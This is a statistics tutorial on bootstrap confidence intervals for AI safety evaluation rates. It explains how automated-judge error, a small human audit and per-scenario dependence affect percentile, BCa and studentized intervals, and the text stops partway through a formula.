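# Bootstrap confidence intervals for safety rates graded by an automated judge and a small human audit

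## The unsafe rate, the judge and the human audit

A bootstrap confidence interval for a safety rate is a range of plausible values for the share of cases in which an AI model misbehaves. The evaluator randomly resamples the collected data many times, recalculates the rate for each resample, and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. Any rate estimated from a sample needs an interval, but safety rates pose a further difficulty because a program grades nearly all the transcripts and people grade only a few hundred.

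An evaluation usually starts from a list of scenarios. A scenario is a prompt, a task or an attack template, such as a request for help with a crime presented as a scene in a play. The evaluator runs the model under test several times on each scenario, because its output varies from run to run, and records each run as a transcript. The aim is to estimate the unsafe rate, θ (theta), which is the share of transcripts that careful human labellers would call unsafe. The safety rate is one minus θ. This definition treats the human label as the truth, although people make mistakes.

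Because human labelling is slow and expensive, a judge (a language model or a trained classifier) labels every transcript safe or unsafe. People also label some of the transcripts, and these form the audit. The example throughout is an invented evaluation in which a model produces 10,000 transcripts, 50 from each of 200 scenarios. People label 500 of them, chosen at random, and find 15 unsafe. The judge flags 20 of those 500 as unsafe, including 12 of the 15 that people found unsafe. It also flags 418 of the 9,500 transcripts that only the judge labels.

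| Audit of 500 transcripts | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsafe | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| People say safe | 8 | 477 | 485 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it flags an unsafe transcript. It flagged 12 of the 15 unsafe transcripts in the audit, so we estimate q1 at 80%. Its specificity, q0, is the probability that it passes a safe transcript. It passed 477 of the 485 safe ones, so we estimate q0 at 98.4%. The estimate of q1 is imprecise because it rests on only 15 transcripts.

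Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for these two. The judge agrees with people on 489 of the 500 transcripts, or 97.8%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 97.0%. Accuracy can mislead with real judges too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges from the research on jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) against the same human labels. On 330 responses, of which people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks, the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct. It made 55 correct flags, 30 false alarms and 18 misses, so it counted 85 successes where people counted 73.

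### Three rates behind one percentage

Suppose people had labelled all 10,000 transcripts and found 300 unsafe. The evaluator would report 3%, which is exact for that batch and needs no interval. An estimate of how often the model would misbehave in new transcripts from the same 200 scenarios must allow for the randomness of its output. An estimate for scenarios of this kind in general, including those nobody has written yet, must also allow for the chance that a different set of 200 would have given a different rate.

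How far these answers differ depends on how the unsafe transcripts are spread over the scenarios. In an extreme case, six scenarios always produce unsafe transcripts and the other 194 never do. Running the same scenarios again would give exactly 300 unsafe transcripts every time, so there is no uncertainty. For new scenarios, however, the 10,000 transcripts provide no more information than 200 observations would, and the 95% margin is about 2.4 percentage points either way. The textbook formula for 10,000 independent observations gives a margin of 0.33 points, which is too wide for the same scenarios and too narrow for new ones.

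In general, let pᵢ be the probability of an unsafe transcript in scenario i, with K scenarios and R transcripts from each. The two variances are then

same scenarios: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (K·R)

new scenarios: [variance of pᵢ between scenarios + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / R] / K

Raising R drives the variance for the same scenarios to zero, but only more scenarios can average out the differences between them.

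Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the gap on programming problems, where a test suite grades each answer and there is little judge error. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems. Pooling a model's 495 runs as if they were independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set, because on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. Repeated runs of a jailbreak scenario may not agree as often, but wherever scenarios differ in how often they elicit unsafe behaviour, pooling still makes the interval too narrow for new scenarios and too wide for the fixed set.

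The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to ask evaluators to say which rate they mean. Its *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed set for reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and the wider population when the problems stand in for tasks at large. Most claims that a model is safe seem to be about the wider population, since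 few users will type the evaluator's 200 prompts. The rate in the batch itself matters when the evaluator is studying only those transcripts, such as a month of logged conversations.

### What the judge's rate measures

All of this assumed human labels on every transcript. With a judge in their place, the percentage of flagged transcripts estimates a different quantity. Call it p, the probability that the judge flags a transcript. Flags come from unsafe transcripts that the judge catches, which make up a share θ·q1 of all transcripts, and from safe ones that it flags by mistake, which make up a share (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Adding them gives

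p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same expression for the share of correct answers. Subtracting θ from both sides makes the bias visible:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1)

False alarms raise the judge's rate, and misses lower it. The two errors cancel when the unsafe rate θ equals (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1). The judge's rate overstates θ when θ is below this value and understates it when θ is above.

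In the audit, the judge raised 8 false alarms and missed 3 unsafe transcripts, so it reports an unsafe rate of 4.0% where people find 3.0%. At the audit's error rates, the judge overstates the unsafe rate when the true rate is below 7.6% and understates it when the true rate is higher. It would report about 1.6% for a model that was never unsafe, 2.4% for one with a true rate of 1%, and 17.3% for one with a true rate of 20%. When unsafe behaviour is rare, nearly every transcript is a possible false alarm and very few are possible misses, so a specificity of 98.4% can be too low.

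The formula also shows that the judge understates changes in the unsafe rate. When θ changes by one point, p changes by q1 + q0 − 1 points, which is 0.78 here. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. If developers cut the unsafe rate by two thirds, from 3% to 1%, the judge's rate would fall by only about two fifths, from 4.0% to 2.4%.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of jailbreak defences, staff at the research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 jailbreak attempts. The automated judge had flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. With these error rates, the measured success rate equals the true rate at about 9% and is too low above that. An attack that truly worked on 75% of requests would appear to work on about 58%. FAR.AI acknowledges that there may be more jailbreaks than its judge found. The error rates need some care,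 because 400 of the 600 attempts came from a sample balanced by the judge's own verdicts, and the miss rate in such a sample may differ from the rate among all attempts.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

An evaluator who ignored the human labels would have 438 flags in 10,000 transcripts, a rate of 4.38%. The textbook 95% confidence interval is

0.0438 ± 1.96 × √(0.0438 × 0.9562 / 10,000)

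or about 4.0% to 4.8%. A 95% confidence interval is the output of a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole study, should produce an interval containing the true value 95% of the time. The share of repetitions in which it really does so is its coverage. When coverage falls below the stated level, the interval undercovers.

Leaving aside the dependence between transcripts of one scenario, the interval from 4.0% to 4.8% has close to 95% coverage for p, but its coverage for θ can be much lower. If the true unsafe rate is 3% and the judge's true error rates are those in the audit, p is 4%. With 1,000 transcripts, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the interval would contain 3% in roughly two studies out of three. With 10,000 transcripts, the margin shrinks to 0.4 points, and the interval would contain 3% in fewer than one study in a thousand. Sampling error falls with the square root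 of the number of transcripts while the one-point bias stays the same, so with enough transcripts the interval is almost certain to miss the true unsafe rate.

The audit alone avoids the bias but gives a wider interval. Its 15 out of 500 is a rate of 3.0%, with an interval of about 1.5% to 4.5% by the same formula. Corrected estimates use the audit to remove the judge's bias from the larger set. Lee and colleagues point out that as the number of judged transcripts grows, the uncertainty they contribute vanishes, and the width of the corrected interval then depends only on the human-labelled set.

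### The error rates of a published benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The judge's unsafe rate was 11.08% on the plain requests and 18.65% on the rewritten ones. Measured against human labels, the judge had passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. This was the best balance among the candidate judges. The team had tuned the judge to let few hazardous responses through, which tends to raise the number of false alarms.

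These figures are inconsistent. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a still larger share of hazardous ones, would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if all of them were safe. Its false-positive rate must therefore have been far lower on the benchmark than on the human-labelled set, which was a separate collection of 859 responses from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. That set may have held more borderline responses, which would raise the judge's measured error rates. Whatever the reason, putting the published error rates into the formula cannot correct the 11.08% and the 18.65%.

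Maple and colleagues conclude that the absolute unsafe rates "should not be treated as precise point estimates". They consider the judge stable enough for relative grades, which divide each model's unsafe rate by a reference model's, because errors common to both should partly cancel. They add that the errors may vary between attacks, hazards and models, so they may not cancel evenly.

Even when a judge has the same error rates on every model, its errors do not cancel in a ratio of unsafe rates, though they preserve the order of the models. Suppose the example judge grades a reference model with a true unsafe rate of 3% and a rival with a true rate of 1%. The true ratio is 0.33, which would earn the rival a "Very Good" on the MLCommons scale, where the limit for that grade is 0.5. The judge reports 4.0% for the reference and 2.4% for the rival, which gives a ratio of 0.61 and a "Good". The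 top grade requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%, and with this judge even a model with no unsafe responses would not be expected to get it.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Comparisons are more seriously distorted when the judge's error rates differ between the things compared. For example, two models might both be unsafe 3% of the time, but the judge might flag 1.6% of the safe transcripts from one and 3% of those from the other, perhaps because the second model writes longer answers. The expected flagged rates would then be 4.0% and 5.3%. With 10,000 independent transcripts from each model, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test in about 99 of 100 studies, entirely because of the judge's errors.

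Researchers often defend tests on judge labels by reporting how well the judge agrees with people. A common measure for yes-or-no labels is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The example judge has a kappa of 0.67, which counts as "substantial agreement" on the usual scale, but it overstates the unsafe rate in the audit by a third.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated biased judges and counted how often tests on their raw scores found a difference where none existed. Such a finding is a false positive of the test, which should occur 5% of the time, not a safe transcript that the judge flags. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, the false-positive rate was highest at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90 on most measures, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably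 because a test detects a judge's systematic bias more easily when the judge has little random noise. The rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. With unbiased simulated judges, it stayed at 5% throughout.

Safe-or-unsafe labels give better results. Arawjo found that with binary data, false positives become rarer as kappa rises, so a higher kappa helps a safety evaluation. But even at a kappa of 0.81, the tests found a non-existent difference about 37% of the time in one of the simulated settings.

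This failure can look ordinary, as Arawjo showed with real data on a rating scale. Arawjo had six language models score 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). The models' averaged scores agreed with the human ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.66, but a test on the raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), chiefly because the models had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. When Arawjo corrected the test with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

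## How the bootstrap works and what it assumes

People labelled 15 of the audit's 500 transcripts unsafe, which gives an estimate of 3.0%. If they had labelled a different 500, they might have found 11 or 19. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate across many repetitions of the same study. An evaluator could find it by drawing many new audits and recording the rate in each, but in practice there is only one audit.

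Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed drawing repeated samples from the data already collected. The observed sample stands in for the population, and the spread of the resampled estimates stands in for the spread across repeated studies. Statisticians make a smaller substitution of this kind when they use an estimated standard deviation in a formula because the true one is unknown. Hesterberg (2014) explains in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the bootstrap substitutes an estimate of the whole distribution.

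The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the n observed units, here the 500 transcripts with human labels.
2. Draw n units from them at random with replacement, so that some transcripts appear several times and others not at all. This is a resample.
3. Calculate the estimate on the resample exactly as on the original data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000, and keep every estimate.
5. Take the standard deviation of these estimates as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% percentile interval.

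Step 2 has to sample with replacement, because otherwise every resample of 500 would be the original audit in a different order. Any given transcript is absent from about 37% of the resamples drawn this way.

### The audit on its own

Each draw from the audit has a 3% chance of producing an unsafe transcript, so the number of unsafe transcripts in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 500 trials. Efron used data of this yes-or-no kind as the simplest example, because the answer needs no simulation. The bootstrap standard error is

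√(0.03 × 0.97 / 500) = 0.0076

or 0.76 percentage points, the same as the textbook formula gives.

The percentiles also follow from the binomial distribution. About 1.7% of resamples contain seven or fewer unsafe transcripts and 3.5% contain eight or fewer, so the 2.5th percentile is eight. Similarly, 96.9% contain 22 or fewer and 98.2% contain 23 or fewer, so the 97.5th percentile is 23. Dividing both by 500 gives a percentile interval of 1.6% to 4.6%, while the textbook formula gives 1.5% to 4.5%.

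For a simple proportion, the bootstrap changes very little. It is more useful for estimates without a convenient formula, because the evaluator only has to change the calculation in step 3. Hesterberg describes a Google project that measured the effect of advertisements by feeding the predictions of one regression model into another. The team could in theory have derived a formula for the standard error, but the derivation was hard and every change to the model would have required a new one, so they used the bootstrap. Estimates that combine human and judge labels raise the same difficulty.

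The bootstrap does not improve the estimate. The resampled rates centre on the observed 3.0%, and taking more resamples does not move them closer to the true rate. The bootstrap also does not detect the judge's bias, because the resamples are drawn from labels that already contain the judge's false alarms and misses. Resampling the 10,000 judge labels gives an interval of about 4.0% to 4.8%, the same as the textbook formula.

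### How many resamples to draw

Because step 4 stops after a finite number of resamples, two people who analyse the same audit will get slightly different answers. Computing time was once expensive enough to limit the number of resamples. Efron reported that 100 resamples of a small classification problem cost about 40 cents on Stanford's computer, and that 1,000 would have cost $4.

In 1993 Efron and Robert Tibshirani suggested that 200 resamples were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. They compared the simulation error with the much larger uncertainty from the original sample. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because computing is now fast and two people with the same data should not reach different conclusions by chance.

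With r resamples, the relative error of the bootstrap standard error is roughly 1/√(2r). That is 5% for 200 resamples and 0.7% for 10,000, or 0.04 and 0.005 points on the audit's 0.76. The ends of a percentile interval need more resamples because they depend on the few estimates in the tails. The share of resamples falling below the true 2.5th percentile has a standard error of

√(0.025 × 0.975 / r)

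With 1,000 resamples, this share will usually lie between 1.5% and 3.5%, and with 10,000 between 2.2% and 2.8%. Hesterberg calculates that keeping it between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability requires about 15,000 resamples. In the audit, the upper limit would differ from 4.6% in about one run in five with 1,000 resamples, and in fewer than one run in a thousand with 10,000.

Too few resamples do not necessarily reduce coverage, since some intervals come out too short and others too long. Hesterberg compares this to tossing a coin to choose between a 94% interval and a 96% one. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, found that studentized intervals, a more elaborate kind, can also keep accurate coverage with a small, fixed number of resamples, but they may be longer.

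### Independent draws from one population

Drawing more resamples reduces only the simulation error. The bootstrap distribution's resemblance to the estimate's real sampling distribution depends on three assumptions: the resampled units are independent draws from one population, the estimate varies smoothly with the data, and the sample reflects the features of the population that matter for the estimate.

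Whether the audit satisfies the first assumption depends on which rate the evaluator wants. The audit very nearly satisfies it for the rate in the batch of 10,000, because the evaluator chose the 500 transcripts at random. Choosing them without replacement makes the true standard error about 0.74 points, slightly smaller than the bootstrap's estimate. The assumption is doubtful for new scenarios, because transcripts from one scenario tend to be safe or unsafe together. In the extreme case where six scenarios always produce unsafe transcripts and the other 194 never do, the standard error for new scenarios would be about 1.4 points, nearly twice the bootstrap's estimate.

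A more drastic case shows how the bootstrap fails here. Suppose a faulty script copies every transcript in the audit 50 times. The file now has 25,000 rows, of which 750 are unsafe, and the rate is still 3.0%. The bootstrap standard error, however, falls to

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 25,000) = 0.0011

or 0.11 points. It has shrunk by a factor of √50, about seven, and the percentile interval has narrowed to between 2.8% and 3.2%, although nobody has labelled another transcript. The output gives no warning. The histogram of resampled rates looks smooth and bell-shaped, and running more resamples only reproduces it.

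An evaluation can produce nearly duplicate results even without a faulty script if the model responds to each scenario in much the same way on every run. If its responses are always unsafe in six of the 200 scenarios and always safe in the rest, the 10,000 transcripts amount to 200 results copied 50 times each.

The bootstrap fails on copied data because it leaves out part of the variance of an average, which in full is

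[sum of the individual variances + sum of the covariances between different units] / n²

Resampling one unit at a time estimates only the first sum. That is enough if the units are independent, because the covariances are then zero. In the copied file, each row has 49 duplicates, and its covariance with each of them equals its own variance. The true variance is therefore 50 times the bootstrap estimate.

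Statisticians knew of this failure within three years of Efron's paper. Singh (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap*, considered sequences in which each observation depends only on its near neighbours. Lahiri's textbook chapter *Bootstrap Methods* sets out the result. As the sample grows, the bootstrap distribution of the average, suitably scaled, settles on a normal distribution with variance σ², the variance of a single observation. The correct variance is

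σ² + 2 × (sum of the covariances between an observation and its later neighbours)

Lahiri gives an example of such a sequence, made by adding to each random number half of the next one. If the random numbers have variance 1, then σ² is 1.25 but the correct variance is 2.25. The bootstrap standard error is therefore about 25% too small. In large samples, a 95% interval would contain the true value only about 86% of the time, and adding observations would not correct this. The usual remedy for grouped data is to resample whole groups.

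Singh also proved that, for independent data, the bootstrap approximates the distribution of a standardised average more accurately than the normal curve. But the theorem excludes data confined to evenly spaced values, such as safe-or-unsafe labels coded as 0 or 1, so it does not guarantee greater accuracy for the audit's rate.

Resampling should normally follow the way the evaluator drew the data, but this can make the standard error too small when the data come in small groups. If an audit took two transcripts from every scenario, the evaluator would resample two with replacement from each pair. The bootstrap standard error would then be too small by a factor of √(1/2), or about 29%, because two observations typically lie closer to their own average than to the true average. Hesterberg met this problem in a British government survey of welfare cheating that had two subjects in each stratum.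 In a single sample of 500, the error is only 0.1%.

### Smooth estimates and representative samples

Efron's argument for the second assumption is easiest to follow when the data fall into a few categories, as they do in the audit. Each transcript belongs to one of four cells, according to its human and judge labels, and any estimate from these labels is a function of the four cell proportions. In resamples, the proportions vary around their observed values much as the observed values vary around the true ones. If the function has continuous derivatives near the true proportions and its first-order variation there is not zero, small changes in the proportions produce nearly proportional changes in the estimate. In large samples, the bootstrap distribution and the real one therefore approach the same normal curve.

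The unsafe rate passes this test easily because it is the sum of two cells. The judge's sensitivity, 12/(12 + 3), is smooth as long as the denominator stays well away from zero, but it becomes unstable when an audit contains only a handful of unsafe transcripts. The bootstrap works even less well for estimates that depend on one or two extreme observations, and Hesterberg notes that it fails altogether for a maximum. Suppose people scored the harm in each transcript on a fine scale and the evaluator reported the highest score. No resample could exceed the highest score in the audit, and about 63% of resamples would match it exactly, even though the next audit might well contain a more harmful transcript.

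The third assumption matters because a resample can contain only what is in the sample. A type of failure that occurs in 0.2% of transcripts would be missing from about 37% of audits of 500 transcripts, and from every resample of those audits. An audit with no unsafe transcripts would give a rate of 0% in every resample, so the interval would have zero width.

*Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) describes the theoretical cases in which the bootstrap fails as pathological and of limited practical importance, but warns that large-sample theory does not always predict how it performs in finite samples. That view of the failure cases may be fair for independent data, but in safety evaluations, transcripts from the same scenario are commonly dependent, and a larger sample does not remove the error this causes.

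### When the percentile interval is justified

Even when all three assumptions hold, percentiles of the resampled estimates are not obviously the right limits for the true rate. The resamples show how estimates scatter around 3.0%, whereas a confidence interval should contain the true rates that are compatible with an estimate of 3.0%.

The usual justification for the percentile interval assumes that there is some increasing function g, such as a logarithm, for which the error g(θ̂) − g(θ) has the same symmetric distribution whatever the true rate θ is. Here θ̂ is the estimate of θ. If this error is within c of zero in 95% of studies, then g(θ̂) ± c is a correct 95% interval on the transformed scale. The transformed resampled estimates scatter around g(θ̂) in the same way, so their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are g(θ̂) − c and g(θ̂) + c. Because g preserves the order of the estimates, reversing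 the transformation gives the same percentiles of the original resampled estimates. The evaluator can therefore use the percentile interval without knowing g.

Unlike the percentile interval, the standard textbook interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, can lead to different conclusions depending on the scale used. In a medical data set that Hesterberg analyses, 55 of 3,338 people with high blood pressure developed cardiovascular disease, against 21 of 2,676 with low blood pressure, a ratio of 2.1. The percentile interval for the ratio is 1.31 to 3.70, whether it is calculated directly or on logarithms and converted back. The standard interval calculated directly is 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, meaning no difference, but the interval calculated on logarithms excludes 1. An analyst using standard intervals to compare the unsafe rates of two models could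 therefore choose the scale that gave the preferred answer.

The objection is that the percentile interval applies the bootstrap errors in the wrong direction. In the audit, the estimate is 3.0% and the percentile interval runs from 1.6% to 4.6%, or from 1.4 points below the estimate to 1.6 points above it. If estimates can be as much as 1.6 points too high or 1.4 points too low, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 4.4%. This range is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate. The statistician Peter Hall called the percentile interval "the wrong pivot, backwards", where a pivot is a quantity whose distribution is the same whatever the true value is.

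The mirror image avoids the reversal but makes the same mistake of treating the error in an estimated rate as a pivot, a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the true rate. With 500 transcripts, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points if the true rate is 1.4% and 0.9 points if it is 4.6%. A good interval must therefore extend further upwards, and even the percentile interval does not extend far enough. It excludes a true rate of 4.7%, although about 4% of audits at that rate would find 15 or fewer unsafe transcripts, more than the 2.5% that the interval should allow on that side. Efron noticed the mirror-image problem in 1979, with the median of 13 observations, and attributed it to the assumption of a pivot rather than to the resampling.

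Hesterberg compared the intervals in simulations with a strongly skewed population. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of the intended 2.5%. The standard t interval needed about 4,800, and the mirror-image interval needed more than 8,000.

The mirror image of the percentile interval does better when the estimate has a simple bias. Suppose estimates are too high by 0.2 standard errors on average, with no skew. A correct 90% interval would extend 1.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.44 above. The percentile interval extends 1.44 below and 1.84 above, because the resamples add the same bias again. In Hesterberg's example of an unbiased but skewed estimate, the percentile interval has nearly the same shape, 1.43 below and 1.81 above, but the correct interval extends 1.13 below and 2.75 above. A lopsided histogram therefore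 does not show which way to adjust the interval, and skew corrections need more information from the data.

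## Bias-corrected, accelerated and studentized intervals

The upper limit of the audit's percentile interval, 1.6% to 4.6%, is too low, and the histogram of resampled rates does not show how much higher it should be. The bias-corrected interval and its successor, BCa, take different percentiles of the same resampled estimates. The studentized interval uses the resamples to approximate the distribution of the estimate's error divided by its standard error. These methods all adjust for the way an estimate scatters around the quantity it estimates. They do not correct the judge's errors, although the word "bias" in two of the names may suggest it.

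### The bias-corrected interval

Efron introduced the bias-corrected interval in 1981 for estimates that fall on one side of the true value more often than on the other. The bias-correction constant, z0, measures the imbalance:

Φ(z0) = probability that the estimate is below the true value

The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given number, so Φ(−1.96) is 2.5% and Φ(0) is 50%. The bias correction z0 is the number for which Φ(z0) equals the probability that an estimate is too low, so z0 is zero if the estimate is too low in half of all studies and 0.25 if it is too low in 60% of them. The true value is unknown, so the evaluator estimates this probability with the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original one.

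The 95% interval then runs from percentile Φ(2z0 − 1.96) of the resampled estimates to percentile Φ(2z0 + 1.96). The formula doubles z0 because the original estimate is biased and resampling adds the same bias again. For the estimate that was too high by 0.2 standard errors on average, z0 is −0.2. The 90% version of the formula then gives the correct limits, 1.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.44 above.

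Chernick (2008), in *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing*, describes a sample of 15 with a correlation of 0.776. If the data are normal, 43.1% of resampled correlations fall below 0.776, so the bias correction z0 is −0.17, and the bias-corrected 90% interval uses the 2.3rd and 90.3rd percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. The percentile interval is 0.536 to 0.911. The bias-corrected interval is 0.488 to 0.900, which is closer to the exact interval of 0.496 to 0.898.

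### The acceleration constant

In 1985 Schenker published an example in which the bias correction did not work well. It involved a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which arises when an analyst estimates a variance from 20 normal observations. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, work through a nearly identical case with 20 degrees of freedom. The estimate is 1, and they calculate how confident the analyst can be that the true value is below 1.5. The percentile method gives 93.0% confidence, because 93.0% of the resampled estimates are below 1.5. But if the true value were 1.5, only 86.3% of studies would produce an estimate above 1, so the confidence should be 86.3%. The bias correction alone reduces it to 89.7%, which removes about half of the error.

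The rest of the gap arises because the standard error grows with the true value. When the true value is 1.5, the standard error is one and a half times as large as when it is 1, so an estimate of 1 is less surprising than the resamples imply. Efron's 1987 BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval adds a constant, the acceleration a, to account for this. In this example, the interval's confidence level is almost exactly right.

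BCa assumes that some increasing function g puts the estimate on a scale where it is normally distributed. On that scale, write φ for the true value g(θ). The estimate then has

standard deviation 1 + aφ, and mean φ − z0(1 + aφ)

The evaluator can place the zero of this scale at the observed estimate. The upper confidence limit is the value of φ at which an estimate of zero or less would have a probability of only 2.5%. Setting z to 1.96, that requires

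φ = (z0 + z)(1 + aφ), or φ = (z0 + z) / (1 − a(z0 + z))

The resampled estimates have mean −z0 and standard deviation 1 on the same scale, so a share Φ(z0 + φ) of them lies below this limit. The limit is therefore at percentile

Φ( z0 + (z0 + z) / (1 − a(z0 + z)) )

of the resamples. The lower limit follows from the same formula with z = −1.96. As with the percentile interval, the evaluator never needs to know g.

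In the formula, the z0 beside z corrects the bias in the original estimate, and the z0 at the front corrects for the same bias recurring in the resamples. When the standard error rises with the true value, the denominator moves the upper limit further from the estimate and the lower limit closer to it. If a is zero, the formula reduces to the bias-corrected interval, and if z0 is also zero, it reduces to the percentile interval.

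To estimate a, the evaluator can leave out each transcript in turn and see how the estimate changes. Let Uᵢ be n − 1 times the average of these leave-one-out estimates minus the one without transcript i. Then

a = (sum of Uᵢ³) / [6 × (sum of Uᵢ²)^(3/2)]

This is a measure of skewness. For an average, it equals one sixth of the skewness of the estimate itself.

The corrections can be large. In one of DiCiccio and Efron's examples, with 20 patients, 1,179 of 2,000 resampled estimates were below the original, which gave a bias correction z0 of 0.226. The acceleration a was 0.105. With these corrections, the 90% interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the resampled estimates, instead of from the 5th to the 95th.

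### BCa for the audit

In the audit, Uᵢ is 0.97 for each of the 15 unsafe transcripts and −0.03 for each of the 485 safe ones. The sum of the cubes is 13.68 and the sum of the squares is 14.55, so

a = 13.68 / (6 × 14.55^(3/2)) = 0.041

The binomial distribution directly gives the shares needed for z0. Of all resamples, 46.4% contain fewer than 15 unsafe transcripts, 10.4% contain exactly 15 and 43.2% contain more. Counting half of the ties as below gives 51.6%, so z0 is 0.040. The audit's rate is unbiased in the usual sense that its average over all possible audits is the true rate. Its z0 is slightly positive because its distribution is skewed. More audits come out too low than too high, but the high ones miss by more on average.

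With these constants, the BCa method uses the 4.1st and 98.7th percentiles. These are 9 and 24 unsafe transcripts, so the interval is 1.8% to 4.8%. Bias correction alone would use the 3.0th and 97.9th percentiles, which are 8 and 23 transcripts, the same as in the percentile interval.

Each limit of a good 95% interval should be a rate at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one has a 2.5% chance of occurring. For counts, *Second Thoughts on the Bootstrap* (Efron, 2003) includes half the probability of the observed value. Calculated this way, the chance of finding 15 or more unsafe transcripts is 1.2% at the percentile interval's lower limit, and the chance of finding 15 or fewer is 3.8% at its upper limit. At the BCa limits, the chances are 3.0% and 2.4%. These chances cannot match 2.5% exactly because each limit has to be a whole number of transcripts divided by 500.

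BCa needs more resamples than the percentile interval when it uses percentiles further out in the tails, where there are fewer resamples. Only about 13 of 1,000 resamples lie above the 98.7th percentile, for example. The bootBCa software manual, on NIST's website, advises against using BCa when it is impossible to draw a large number of resamples. SciPy's *bootstrap* function uses BCa and draws 9,999 resamples by default.

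### Ties change the answer

DiCiccio and Efron's formula for z0 counts only the resampled estimates strictly below the original. This makes no difference for continuous measurements, which almost never produce ties. In the audit, the formula leaves out the 10.4% of resamples that tie with the original at exactly 15 unsafe transcripts, and z0 becomes −0.09.

MedCalc's *A technical note on the computation of BCa bootstrap confidence intervals* explains why its software counts half of the ties. If the original estimate is 5 and nine resampled estimates are the numbers 1 to 9, their distribution is symmetric around 5 and z0 should be zero. Only four of the nine are below 5, however, so the strict count finds a bias where there is none. JMP, another statistics program, counts all the ties as below when it calculates the bias-corrected interval. Applying each rule to the audit's BCa interval gives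 three answers:

| Resamples counted as below the estimate | z0 | Percentiles used | BCa interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 unsafe | −0.09 | 2.4th and 97.4th | 1.6% to 4.6% |
| Fewer than 15, plus half of those with 15 | 0.04 | 4.1st and 98.7th | 1.8% to 4.8% |
| 15 or fewer unsafe | 0.17 | 6.8th and 99.4th | 2.0% to 5.0% |

With the strict count, which excludes ties, BCa gives the percentile interval again, so an evaluator could report a BCa interval without having corrected anything. A larger audit narrows the differences between the three intervals but does not reduce the effect of the counting rule relative to the correction. For a rate θ, counting half of the ties instead of none raises z0 by about 1/(2√(nθ(1 − θ))), while the correct z0 is about (1 − 2θ)/(6√(nθ(1 − θ))). When unsafe behaviour is rare, the effect of the rule is therefore about three times the correction.

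Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating z0 from a formula. DiCiccio and Efron describe an approximation to BCa, called ABC, that needs no resampling. For an average, ABC sets z0 equal to the acceleration a. In the audit, it gives an interval of 1.7% to 4.8%.

### The studentized interval

Efron had already suggested in 1979 that the bootstrap could estimate the distribution of an error divided by its standard error. This is the quantity in Student's t-test, hence the names studentized interval and bootstrap-t. For each resample, the evaluator calculates the rate θ̂\*, its standard error se\*, and

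T\* = (θ̂\* − θ̂) / se\*

The 95% interval is then

θ̂ − se × (97.5th percentile of T\*) to θ̂ − se × (2.5th percentile of T\*)

where se is the standard error from the original data. The upper percentile sets the lower limit because an estimate that is too high means that the true value is below it.

In the audit, a resample with eight unsafe transcripts has a rate of 1.6% and a standard error of 0.56 points, so T\* is −2.49. A resample with 23 has a rate of 4.6% and a standard error of 0.94 points, so T\* is 1.71. These are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With the original standard error of 0.76 points, the interval is

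3.0% − 1.71 × 0.76 to 3.0% + 2.49 × 0.76

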